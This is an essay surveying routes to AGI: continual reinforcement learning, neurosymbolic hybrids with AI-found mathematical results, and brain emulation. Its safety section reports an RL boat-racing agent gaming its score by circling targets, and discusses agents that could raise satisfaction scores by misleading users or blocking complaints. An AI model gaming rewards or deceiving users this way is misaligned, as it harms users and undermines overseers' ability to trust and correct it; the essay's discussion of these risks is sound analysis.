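AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, though that figure is a little misleading because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games in parallel. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It had also discovered the most common human openings by itself. Chess programmers complained that Stockfish had too little memory in the match, but AlphaZero won a longer rematch in 2018 under fairer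 conditions.

Board games suit this method unusually well. The program knew the rules perfectly, so it could work out exactly where any sequence of moves would lead. Every game ended with a clear result. Even random play sometimes produces a winner, so the network had something to learn from at the start, and its opponent improved at the same rate. Games were also quick to play, so AlphaZero could train on 44 million games of chess, which would take about 5,000 years at an hour each.

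A system learning to run a clinic would have none of these advantages. A treatment may take years to show results, doctors may disagree about what counts as success, and nobody can treat the same patient 44 million times. Random actions would almost never produce a good outcome to learn from.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which could plan without being given a game's rules. It learned a predictive model of each game and planned with that instead. It still needed a simulator to play in and a score to learn from.

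AlphaZero's generality was also limited. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Only the learning procedure was general, and Silver is betting that a more advanced one could master almost anything. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this type never moved from simulators to open-ended problems. They say this is why the field turned to human data, which covered a huge variety of tasks.

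### Forgetting old skills

AlphaZero stopped learning when its training ended, as LLMs do. Continuing the training does not solve this, because networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose a network has learned French and its developer now trains it only on law. Each step moves the parameters a small distance, set by a step size η, in the direction that reduces the error on law. The error on French then changes by about

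−η ∇L_French · ∇L_law

where each ∇L is a gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises that error fastest. If the gradients point in similar directions, the network's French improves too. If they point in opposite directions, its French gets worse, and later steps do not repair the damage because the training data no longer contains any French. Once the network has learned French as well as it can, its French gradient is close to zero, and almost any large movement makes things worse.

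Mixing old material with the new prevents much of this. In practice, developers with a lot of new data usually discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data combined, according to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). Each retraining of an LLM can cost millions of dollars.

### Losing the ability to learn

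Dohare, Sutton and colleagues studied a different problem, loss of plasticity. A network that trains for long enough can lose its ability to learn anything new, whether or not it remembers the old material.

To show this, they turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, into a long series of small tasks. In each task, a network learned from 1,200 pictures to tell two types of object apart, such as cats and houses. It was then tested on 200 other pictures before moving on to a new pair. The tasks did not get harder on average, so falling scores would mean the network was getting worse at learning. Networks scored up to 88 percent on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

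A simulated four-legged robot did worse still. It learned to walk with PPO, a standard RL algorithm that developers have also used to train LLMs on human feedback. When Dohare and colleagues changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the robot adapted less and less well. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. An RL agent's data changes whenever its own behaviour changes, so it can lose plasticity even in an unchanging environment.

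Many of the networks' artificial neurons, or units, had come to respond to almost no inputs, and others had become near copies of each other. A network starts with small random parameters, which give its units a variety of responses to build on. Ordinary training gradually uses up this variety without replacing it.

Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps adding some. Alongside normal training, it keeps a running score u of each unit's usefulness:

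u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's current output, and Σ|w| is the sum of the sizes of its connections to the next layer. A unit scores low if its output is near zero or its outgoing connections are weak. Occasionally, the algorithm picks the lowest-scoring unit and gives it new random incoming connections. It sets the outgoing connections to zero, so that the new unit does not at first affect the network's output, and protects the unit from replacement until it has had time to become useful. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 training steps in a layer of 512.

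With this change, networks kept learning well across 5,000 picture tasks. The robot, trained with the change and a slight penalty on large parameters, kept improving when the friction was constant. In another test, a network learned to recognise 100 types of object, adding five at a time. Ordinary training left it 5 percent less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100, and continual backpropagation removed the difference.

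It is unclear how far this applies to LLMs, because Dohare and colleagues did not test any. A systematic study would have cost too much. In their simpler tests, larger networks lost less plasticity, and the loss may not appear over only a few tasks. A familiar penalty on large parameters was enough to preserve plasticity on the picture tasks, so developers may not need a new algorithm.

Sutton now goes further and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The 2024 results don't establish this. In the test with 100 types of object, the network kept training on the old types along with the new ones, so that the experiment would measure plasticity rather than forgetting.

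### OaK and the big world hypothesis

Sutton's design for a complete agent is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes its three special features: every part of the agent learns continually, every parameter has its own step size, and the agent keeps inventing new abstractions.

Giving each parameter its own step size could reduce forgetting. The agent could change parameters that capture stable facts very slowly and those that track a changing situation quickly, but it has to learn these step sizes as it goes. Standard methods may not be good at this, since *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) cites evidence that two popular ones, including Adam, adapt step sizes badly even in a simple continual task.

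The agent creates abstractions in five steps, which a household robot can illustrate:

1. It constructs a feature that describes part of its situation, such as "the door is open".
2. It sets itself the task of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option, which is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. In this case, it turns the handle and pushes until the door is open.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will be afterwards.
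5. It plans with that model, treating "open the door" as a single step on the way to fetching a parcel.

In OaK, features built from earlier features would allow longer and more abstract plans. LeCun's proposal to stack predictors has the same aim, and both are unfinished. When Sutton presented OaK in 2025, he said that some parts would be ready once continual deep learning worked, and that for others there were many ideas but no specific proposal.

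Sutton's reason for making everything learn continually is the "big world hypothesis", which he shares with his former student Khurram Javed. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore always approximate, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is and what it is doing, so it has to keep updating. For the same reason, Sutton and Javed call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". It is hard to deny that the world is that complex. But it doesn't follow that an agent has to update its parameters, because it could keep general knowledge there and look up or write down the details of its present situation.

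### What the two companies have shown

When Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026, Sutton said that current deep learning methods were "weak and inefficient" and needed "fundamentally new ideas", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. This judgement is harsher than the one he and Silver had published 15 months earlier. Oak Lab's first research post compares a training method called NetworkIDBD with ordinary gradient descent. The name refers to IDBD, a method Sutton published in 1992 that raises a parameter's step size when successive updates push the parameter in the same direction and lowers it when they keep reversing. The post therefore concerns one component of OaK, and a working agent would need all of them.

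Sutton also argues that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. This claim is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results of 2026, unless the credit goes to the proof checkers. It fits the evidence better in fields without a checker, where models have judged research proposals badly.

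Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has far more money. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest first funding round. Kahn also reports that it has since hired several researchers behind AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. The company has no product and has reported no research results. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin say it plans to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining.

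A superlearner that starts without human data is a much bolder plan than AlphaProof, which started with human proofs. Silver and Sutton note that human data reduced the need for exploration, since a model trained on text about a task can start with plausible attempts. A superlearner would have to find its first successes by accident or through some form of curiosity-driven exploration. This worked in Go, but nobody has shown that it works for writing a contract or designing a drug.

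### Whether extended models can do the same job

People who favour extending LLMs can reply that an agent may, in practice, learn from experience without changing its parameters. A long input can hold a project's full history, and written notes can carry lessons from one project to the next. RL with verifiable rewards already lets models learn from practice. When developers train the next version, they can include what the last one learned, along with old data to prevent forgetting.

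Notes and periodic retraining may be enough for many jobs. New versions now arrive every few months, faster than most professions change. Notes also have some advantages over parameters, because a manager can read, correct or delete them. But notes only help with lessons that a model can put into words and find again later. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it had to rely on its own notes, which suggests that this is a real weakness. Periodic retraining may never include what an agent learned inside one company, because that company may not want to share it.

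RL in practice environments has limits too. Transformer points out that animals learn even when it is unclear which action deserves a reward, while LLMs still struggle to do this and still get most of their knowledge from human text.

Some researchers have let LLMs update their parameters during use. In 2025, a group at MIT built SEAL, in which a model reads a passage, writes its own study material about it and trains on that material. RL rewards the material that leads to the best answers later. This raised the model's score on questions about the passage, answered without access to it, from 33 to 47 percent. But when the model studied many passages in a row, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. In early 2026, another group applied RL to single hard problems while a model was working on them, and improved a known bound in a mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős. The goal was one excellent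 solution, so it did not matter if the model forgot everything else. Both systems were LLMs with an extra training step, so even if continual learning turns out to require changing parameters, extending current models might provide it.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep parameters frozen. A company can serve millions of customers with one model, whereas a model that learned from each customer individually would need a separate set of changes for each. Safety tests done before release would also become less informative as the model changed.

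### Safety

In OpenAI's early days, its researchers trained an RL agent to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. They expected it to finish the race, but it drove in circles and hit the same few targets repeatedly because that earned plenty of points. Transformer notes that similar behavior would be much more serious in a system managing a hospital or a power grid.

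Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now heads Convergent Research, told Transformer that LLMs might be safer than agents that learn only from experience. A model that predicts human text picks up a rough average of human values, which developers can then adjust, whereas an agent that learns only from reward has no such starting point. Marblestone thinks we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising LLMs first. The advantage may be shrinking, though, as RL takes up more of LLM training.

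Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents could be harder to understand if they reason in non-human terms. They also see some benefits. An agent that keeps learning could detect that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour, and users could correct a bad reward before it did serious harm. The time needed for real-world experiments might also slow down AI that improves itself.

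The correction mechanism has an obvious weakness, because an agent can also raise a satisfaction score by misleading the user or making it hard to complain. *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, argues that the plan leaves the technical question open. In a discussion of the reply, its author expected companies to train much of the flagrant lying and cheating out of current reasoning models, but stressed that the worry is about future systems in which RL is far more central. Silver and Sutton themselves say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

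### Milestones

Some milestones on this route are easy to define. One is a network that has trained on thousands of tasks and still learns the next one as well as a fresh network does. Small networks did this in 2024, and researchers could test whether larger ones can too. An important milestone for Silver's approach would be a system that reaches Olympiad standard in mathematics with only axioms and a proof checker. AlphaProof reached that standard, but it also learned from human proofs. No published trend indicates when a system might do it without them.

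Oak Lab's target is a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Parameter count and power use are easy to check, but there is no agreed test for staying coherent. A single data-centre AI chip draws 700 watts or more, and better hardware might close part of that gap without any progress in learning. OaK's components give a rough order of work, starting with reliable continual learning, but no dates.

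The most important milestone for AGI is probably an agent that gets lastingly better at a job over a year. A fair test would compare the agent with a copy whose parameters were frozen but which had access to the same notes and records, to measure how much the parameter changes had added. The test would take a year, and its result would depend heavily on the job.

Researchers also disagree about how to score continual learning in general. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that several foundations of standard RL conflict with continual learning, including the focus on finding an optimal policy and the use of expected total reward as the main measure of success. AlphaZero's designers could measure how well it played after training ended. But if the world is always bigger than the agent, learning never ends, and there may be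 no best behavior to measure progress against.

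## Joining neural networks to symbolic reasoning

Sutton and Silver expect abstract thought to develop from an agent's own experience. Supporters of neurosymbolic AI doubt that a neural network can develop it alone, whatever it learns from, and want to join the network to a system that follows explicit rules.

A symbolic system might store the rule "if x is a parent of y, and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z". Because x, y and z can stand for anyone, the rule works for people who appeared in no example. If the facts are right, the answer is always right, and the system can list the steps it took. A neural network has none of these properties by design. After training, its answers may fit the rule, but nothing guarantees that they will in an unusual case. It can also write out its reasoning, but the written steps may not be how it reached the answer.

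### Early rule-based programs

Most AI research from the 1950s to the 1980s relied on symbols. In 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford asked doctors how they diagnose bacterial infections and turned the answers into several hundred if-then rules. Their program, MYCIN, could justify a diagnosis by showing the rules behind it. In a 1979 blind comparison of MYCIN with Stanford doctors, specialists accepted 65 percent of the program's treatment plans for meningitis, slightly more than they accepted from any of the doctors.

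These programs broke down outside the cases their authors had foreseen. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out that MYCIN would treat cholera with two weeks of antibiotics and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of the disease first. Transformer notes that anything the doctors could not put into words never entered the program. Writing more rules didn't solve this. The Cyc project began recording common sense by hand in 1984, but after decades and millions of entries it had not produced general intelligence. The main reason for combining symbolic programs with neural networks is that the networks are good at what these programs lacked, such as recognising a rash or guessing what a vague sentence means.

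### Three ways to combine them

In the first kind of hybrid, a network proposes and a symbolic system verifies. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, proves theorems in geometry. Such proofs often need a point or line that isn't in the original problem. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, it helps to mark the midpoint of the third side. AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine derives everything it can from the known facts. If that doesn't prove the theorem, a small language model suggests something to add to the diagram, and the engine tries again. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 Olympiad problems, and with the language model it solved 25.

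A network can also write programs. FunSearch, another DeepMind system, asks an LLM for short programs, runs and scores them, and puts the best ones back into the LLM's input as a starting point for the next attempt. In 2023 it found a set of 512 points, no three of them in a line, in an eight-dimensional grid with three positions in each direction. The largest such set known before then had 496 points. The LLM wrote a formula for ranking the grid's points, and another program used the ranking to build the set.

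The third kind of hybrid keeps an explicit store of concepts and adds to it. DreamCoder, which a group led from MIT published in 2021, solves small problems by combining functions from a library. It then saves pieces that recur in its solutions as new functions, while a network learns which functions a new problem is likely to need. Starting with simple list operations, DreamCoder built a function that finds the nth largest number, and then used that function to sort lists. The network only chooses functions from the library, and a separate routine edits the library. Some researchers now want LLMs to help edit it too.

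### Marcus's argument for hybrids

Gary Marcus has argued for combining networks with symbols since the 1990s. The argument has four steps:

1. Much of human thought uses rules that hold for every value of a variable.
2. A network that learns from examples picks up such rules only approximately, and is reliable only on cases similar to its examples.
3. More examples widen the range of familiar cases but can never cover all of them.
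4. AGI therefore needs a part that handles variables and rules explicitly, as well as a network that learns from data.

In 1998 Marcus supported the second step with a simple experiment. He trained a network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. People who see such examples and are then given 1111 answer 1111, but the network output 1110, because the part that produced the last digit had never had to produce a 1.

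Transformers avoid this failure because they use the same parameters at every position, and attention can copy a token from any position. But they have had similar trouble with other rules. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 percent of the time, although it could presumably have explained the method. Later models do better by writing out the working, and a model that uses a calculator can get the right answer however long the numbers are.

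Marcus counts a model's use of a calculator as evidence for hybrid systems. In a 2025 essay, he argued that OpenAI and xAI had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI by letting their models run Python code. This fairly describes what the companies did, but adding a tool extends current models, so it weakens the case for a separate route. The argument would support a new paradigm only if the symbolic part did something that a network with tools cannot.

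Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thinking Beyond Tokens* that the weaknesses of LLMs in abstraction, causal reasoning and memory are "architectural, not parametric", and that scale therefore cannot remove them. They name neurosymbolic systems as one of several building blocks of AGI. But their evidence comes from models such as GPT-4, and newer models with much the same architecture have overcome some of those weaknesses.

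### Cao's claim about new ideas

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now heads the startup Unreasonable Labs, has a different reason for wanting to add symbolic reasoning to LLMs. Cao told the publication Transformer that an LLM is like a net. More data and parameters make it denser, but "there are always some small holes in it". In Cao's view, people think with a graph of connected concepts that they keep revising, which may be how our ancestors arrived at ideas such as number. An LLM's architecture and parameters stay the same after training, so Cao argues that it can recombine what it has stored but needs a symbolic procedure to extend its concepts and produce a truly new idea.

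Cao's inference that an LLM with fixed parameters must have a fixed set of ideas is doubtful. An LLM can define a new term in its own text and then reason with it, much as a mathematician does on paper. Symbolic systems also recombine what they have. Every function in DreamCoder's library, for example, can be broken down into the functions the system started with. Cao's remedy therefore works only if recombination can yield new ideas, in which case the argument doesn't rule out LLMs. Cao's point about retaining new concepts is stronger, because an LLM with frozen parameters loses a new concept unless it is saved in notes or included in the next round of training.

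Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million in March 2026 and markets its system as a source of scientific hypotheses. In its published example, an engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system suggested a layered lattice covered in scales, like a butterfly's wing. Two journalists at Transformer then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got a similar suggestion, which they, as non-experts, found passable. Scientists have published papers on such lattices for decades, so both systems may have drawn on existing work. The example is therefore weak evidence that the symbolic part adds ideas an LLM could not produce.

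### Two results in mathematics

Mathematics is a better test of Cao's claim, but only if the answer was not already published. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that 14 of 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős turned out to be in earlier papers. Two results from late 2026 are much harder to explain by earlier publication.

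One concerns 3-SAT, a problem about a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. With n switches there are 2^n settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying them all. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, says that there is some constant c > 0 for which every algorithm needs time 2^(cn). In October 2026, internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, for a list of m conditions, as

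(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O( ) notation hides constant factors, but log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any c, however small, the exponent eventually falls below cn. The ratio shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.75 when n is 2^64 and still 0.31 when n is 2^1024. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The discovery matters for theory because hundreds of papers had assumed that ETH was true.

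The other result settles the invariant subspace problem. A rotation of ordinary space leaves its axis in place, and mathematicians call such an axis an invariant subspace. For decades they asked whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles, like ordinary space) also leaves some smaller closed subspace in place. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators with no such subspace, but they did so in Banach spaces, which need not have angles. In December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample in Hilbert space that an internal Claude model had found. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) notes that two preprints from 2023, one of them by Enflo, had argued for the opposite answer.

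The model could not have found the answer in either case by looking it up or by following majority opinion. The refutation of ETH contradicted what most researchers in the field had assumed for 27 years.

### What the network and the checker did

Anthropic says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that Claude, a neural network, found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and "no human input", and that researchers then helped to improve the presentation. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models also wrote Anthropic's formal proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

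Lean confirmed that each step followed from the ones before, but it suggested nothing and could not check whether the theorem in the file was the intended one. Of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October, about 38 did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper, so somebody has to read the formal statement. Szeider read the one for OpenAI's refutation and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly slower algorithm that still refutes ETH. Go Check Yourself tested the statement of the invariant subspace result by deleting the requirement that the subspace be closed. The theorem is false without that requirement, and the proof failed as it should. The intact version passed three separate proof checkers.

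Both camps can therefore claim these results. Supporters of extension can point out that a language model made the discoveries and that Lean was a separate tool, as it is for a human mathematician. Supporters of hybrids can reply that the neural network and the symbolic system together produced something more trustworthy than the network could have alone. The checker may also have helped train the model, if the companies used proof checking as a reward.

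AlphaGeometry's language model could prove nothing without its symbolic engine. Claude's algorithm, however, could have been studied without Lean, and the complexity theorists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. Lean mainly let others trust the result sooner, which matters a great deal when AI produces proofs in bulk. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes how OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one night, too many for anyone to read quickly. They solved 372 open problems, although OpenAI's AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given. On this evidence, extending current models deserves more credit for the discoveries than the hybrid approach, which deserves credit for making them reliable.

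The results also refute Cao's claim in its plain form, since these models produced arguments that nobody had thought of. Cao could reply that the models used existing mathematics to answer questions people had already asked, and never came up with a concept as new as number or entropy. That may be true, but few people meet that standard. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, suspects that 99 percent of all theorems use known mathematics.

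A milder version of the claim has better support. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts a form of "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. According to Novaknown, the first version of OpenAI's ETH proof was unreadable, and a team spent ten days rewriting it. The models were better at producing a correct argument than at finding the concept that makes it clear, and these seem to be separate skills.

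### The Bitter Lesson objection

Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods using more computing power overtake hand-built knowledge, which seems to count against this whole route. An example in Qureshi and colleagues shows the pattern. Tree of Thoughts, a hand-written procedure that makes a model explore several lines of reasoning and backtrack from bad ones, raised GPT-4's success on a number puzzle from 4 to 74 percent. Reasoning models have since learned to try and abandon approaches in their own text, so they need such a procedure much less.

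But symbolic methods need not contain hand-written knowledge. A program that searched a large amount of raw data for the network of causes that best explained it would be symbolic, and would improve with more computing power. FunSearch is similar, since more computing power lets it try more programs, and search is one of the two methods that Sutton recommends. Proof checking also scales to long proofs, such as the 17.4-million-line formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

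The reply works for checkers and search but not for rules like MYCIN's. It is limited even for search, because the number of possible programs, like the number of possible robot plans, grows exponentially with length, and the best available guide for the search is usually a neural network. Better hybrids may therefore depend mostly on better networks. Checkers seem more likely to last, because a network that learned to check proofs could still make a mistake on an unusual one.

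### Milestones

Some progress on this route is easy to measure. In OpenAI's October files, about 13 percent of the formal statements did not match the claim in the paper. A milestone could be a mismatch rate below 1 percent on a large random sample, as judged by mathematicians who did not build the system. If companies published such figures for each new model, forecasters could extrapolate them.

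Doing the same outside mathematics is a bigger step towards AGI. Lean works because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. A checker for a medical diagnosis would need a formal description of the patient, and MYCIN's developers found that such descriptions leave out a lot. Tax law might be a more realistic start, since much of it consists of explicit rules. A system could translate a person's circumstances into the terms those rules use, and a panel of accountants could look for errors.

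Cao's route needs a fair test that compares the same LLM with and without the store of concepts, using the same computing power, on problems whose answers are unpublished. If the hybrid did clearly better, that would be the first good evidence that the store helps. The most ambitious milestone would be an AI system introducing a concept that researchers then use in their own work. Anyone could check this by counting later papers that use the concept, but only years afterwards, and we have no trend from which to predict when it would first happen.

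## Copying the brain

Copying the human brain would, in principle, avoid the need to work out how a machine could think, which every route discussed so far requires. The brain already does everything AGI has to do, so a program that reproduced its workings closely enough should do the same, even if nobody understood how.

Three approaches start from this idea. Whole brain emulation copies one particular brain, including what its owner has learned. A generic simulation builds an average brain from statistics on cell types and how densely they connect. Brain-like AI copies only the brain's methods of learning and uses them to train a new system.

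Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like the original because the same internal causes produce its behavior. They contrast this with an LLM trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style perfectly but, if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, would probably invent one. An emulation would either remember the event or find that it had no memory of it.

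The best-known generic simulation is the Blue Brain Project's model of part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. The project had no wiring diagram to copy, so its software filled the space with typical neurons, connected those whose branches came close together, and removed connections until their density matched measurements. The model's activity resembled that of living animals, but many different settings can produce similar activity, so the match does not show that the wiring is right. Other researchers have run simplified models with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. These models show that computers can handle a simulation of that size, but their wiring is based on averages and so contains nothing that any person has learned.

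### Preserving, scanning and tracing

The standard plan for emulation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford. In outline, it has five stages:

1. Preserve the brain so that its fine structure stays intact.
2. Scan it in enough detail to see each synapse.
3. Trace the wiring, by following every neuron through the images.
4. Infer how each cell behaves from its shape, its chemistry and other evidence.
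5. Run the resulting model, with a body and surroundings for it to interact with.

Preservation is probably the smallest obstacle. Chemical fixatives can hold a brain's structure in place, and in 2018 a team won a prize for preserving a whole pig brain with its synapses still visible under a microscope.

Scanning then destroys the brain, because a machine cuts it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and an electron microscope photographs each one. The largest piece of mouse brain densely mapped this way is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the whole. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and imaging it produced more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, so this is one of the few datasets with both wiring and activity from the same animal. Another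 group has scanned a cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. The first release of that data included only 104 fully checked neurons.

Tracing has gone furthest in the fruit fly. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. In October 2024, FlyWire, a collaboration based at Princeton, published a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The corrections took 33 person-years. In September 2026, researchers published a map of a male fly with 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. This map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a model based on it can send signals to a simulated body. Two projects have also imaged whole brains of young zebrafish in enough detail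 to see synapses, but people are still correcting the tracing.

Mammals have larger and more complicated neurons, so correcting the tracing takes much longer. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each human neuron they checked. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million working years. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million and correcting it would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

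Those correction costs are already out of date. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods make far fewer errors, which brings the cost of correction down to about that of imaging, at least for volumes of a cubic millimetre. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, uses a different method, which makes each neuron produce its own combination of 18 marker proteins. If software loses track of a branch, it can look for a nearby fragment with the same combination. In a small piece of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as it was with single-colour labelling.

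### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect and how many synapses join them. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists some of what it omits, including the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. Modellers have to measure these, guess them or adjust them until the model behaves correctly.

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues tested how far the wiring alone could go. They gave every neuron in the fly brain the same simple rule:

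τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage, I is the input from other neurons, and τ sets how quickly the voltage drifts back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. Each time neuron *j* fires, it changes the input to neuron *i* in proportion to

W × A_ij

where A_ij is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, with a minus sign if *j* inhibits other cells. W is a single constant for the entire brain, and it was the only number the researchers had to fit. They chose it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would produce a realistic response in a neuron that extends its mouthparts.

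Researchers compared 164 of this crude model's predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91 percent were correct. Most of the predictions concerned two well-studied circuits, one for feeding and one for cleaning the antennae. The model's neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, and the model omits direct electrical connections between cells and most of the effects of brain chemicals such as dopamine. Even so, the result is good evidence that wiring determines much of a fly's behaviour.

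Checking a model against a whole brain at work is much harder, because nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. In the worm *C. elegans*, the best recordings cover about half of the neurons. In young zebrafish, they cover more than 70,000 of roughly 100,000, but with only about one measurement a second. The fastest neurons fire around a hundred times faster than such methods can follow. Microscopes can film a fly's whole brain at 28 frames a second, but not clearly enough to distinguish individual cells. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, a little over 1 percent of the brain.

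### The worm

People usually cite the worm *C. elegans* to show that a wiring diagram is not enough to copy a brain. The worm has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986 after 15 years of work. Forty years later, nobody has a model that reproduces everything it does.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011, has simulated basic crawling. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 of the worm's neurons in great detail inside a simulated body, and it can wriggle towards a food-like chemical. BAAIWorm cannot learn, whereas real worms learn to avoid smells they associate with harm.

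Part of the difficulty is that signals in the worm's head often travel differently from what the wiring predicts. Francesco Randi and colleagues showed this in 2023 by stimulating neurons one at a time and watching how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. One reason for the mismatch is that neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they do not touch. In addition, as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

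The delay is weaker evidence than it seems, because for most of those 40 years researchers lacked the tools to collect the missing data. They first controlled the worm's neurons with light in 2005, and tracking its cells is still difficult because its body constantly bends. Zanichelli and colleagues also blame the delay on scattered funding and a lack of coordination.

More data does seem to help. In one study, neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict brain activity about 20 steps ahead, or roughly 14 seconds. The errors shrank steadily as the amount of data grew. Extrapolating that trend suggests that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, which is a milestone researchers could plan for. But predicting activity is easier than reproducing its causes, and a model could predict activity without being an emulation.

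### Running the model

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of the fly brain to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model cannot form memories, because the strengths of its synapses are fixed. The article's summary gives the model's "behavior accuracy" as 91%. Shiu's model, which had no body, also scored 91%, so the figure probably does not measure how well the simulated body moves.

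After the release of the male connectome, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source code was available and found that most did not show a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, for example, had trained heavily on one song and made little use of what it saw. In other cases, the performance came mainly from a flexible network trained on top of the connectome.

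Computing power is not the main obstacle, even for much larger brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would fit on a handful of current AI chips. A detailed human model might need 3 to 5 petabytes, according to the forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, whose author used Claude for many of the calculations. That would fill at least 37,500 Nvidia H100 chips, unless someone found a way to compress the model. This is expensive, but the largest AI companies already run clusters of that size.

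### From fly to mouse to human

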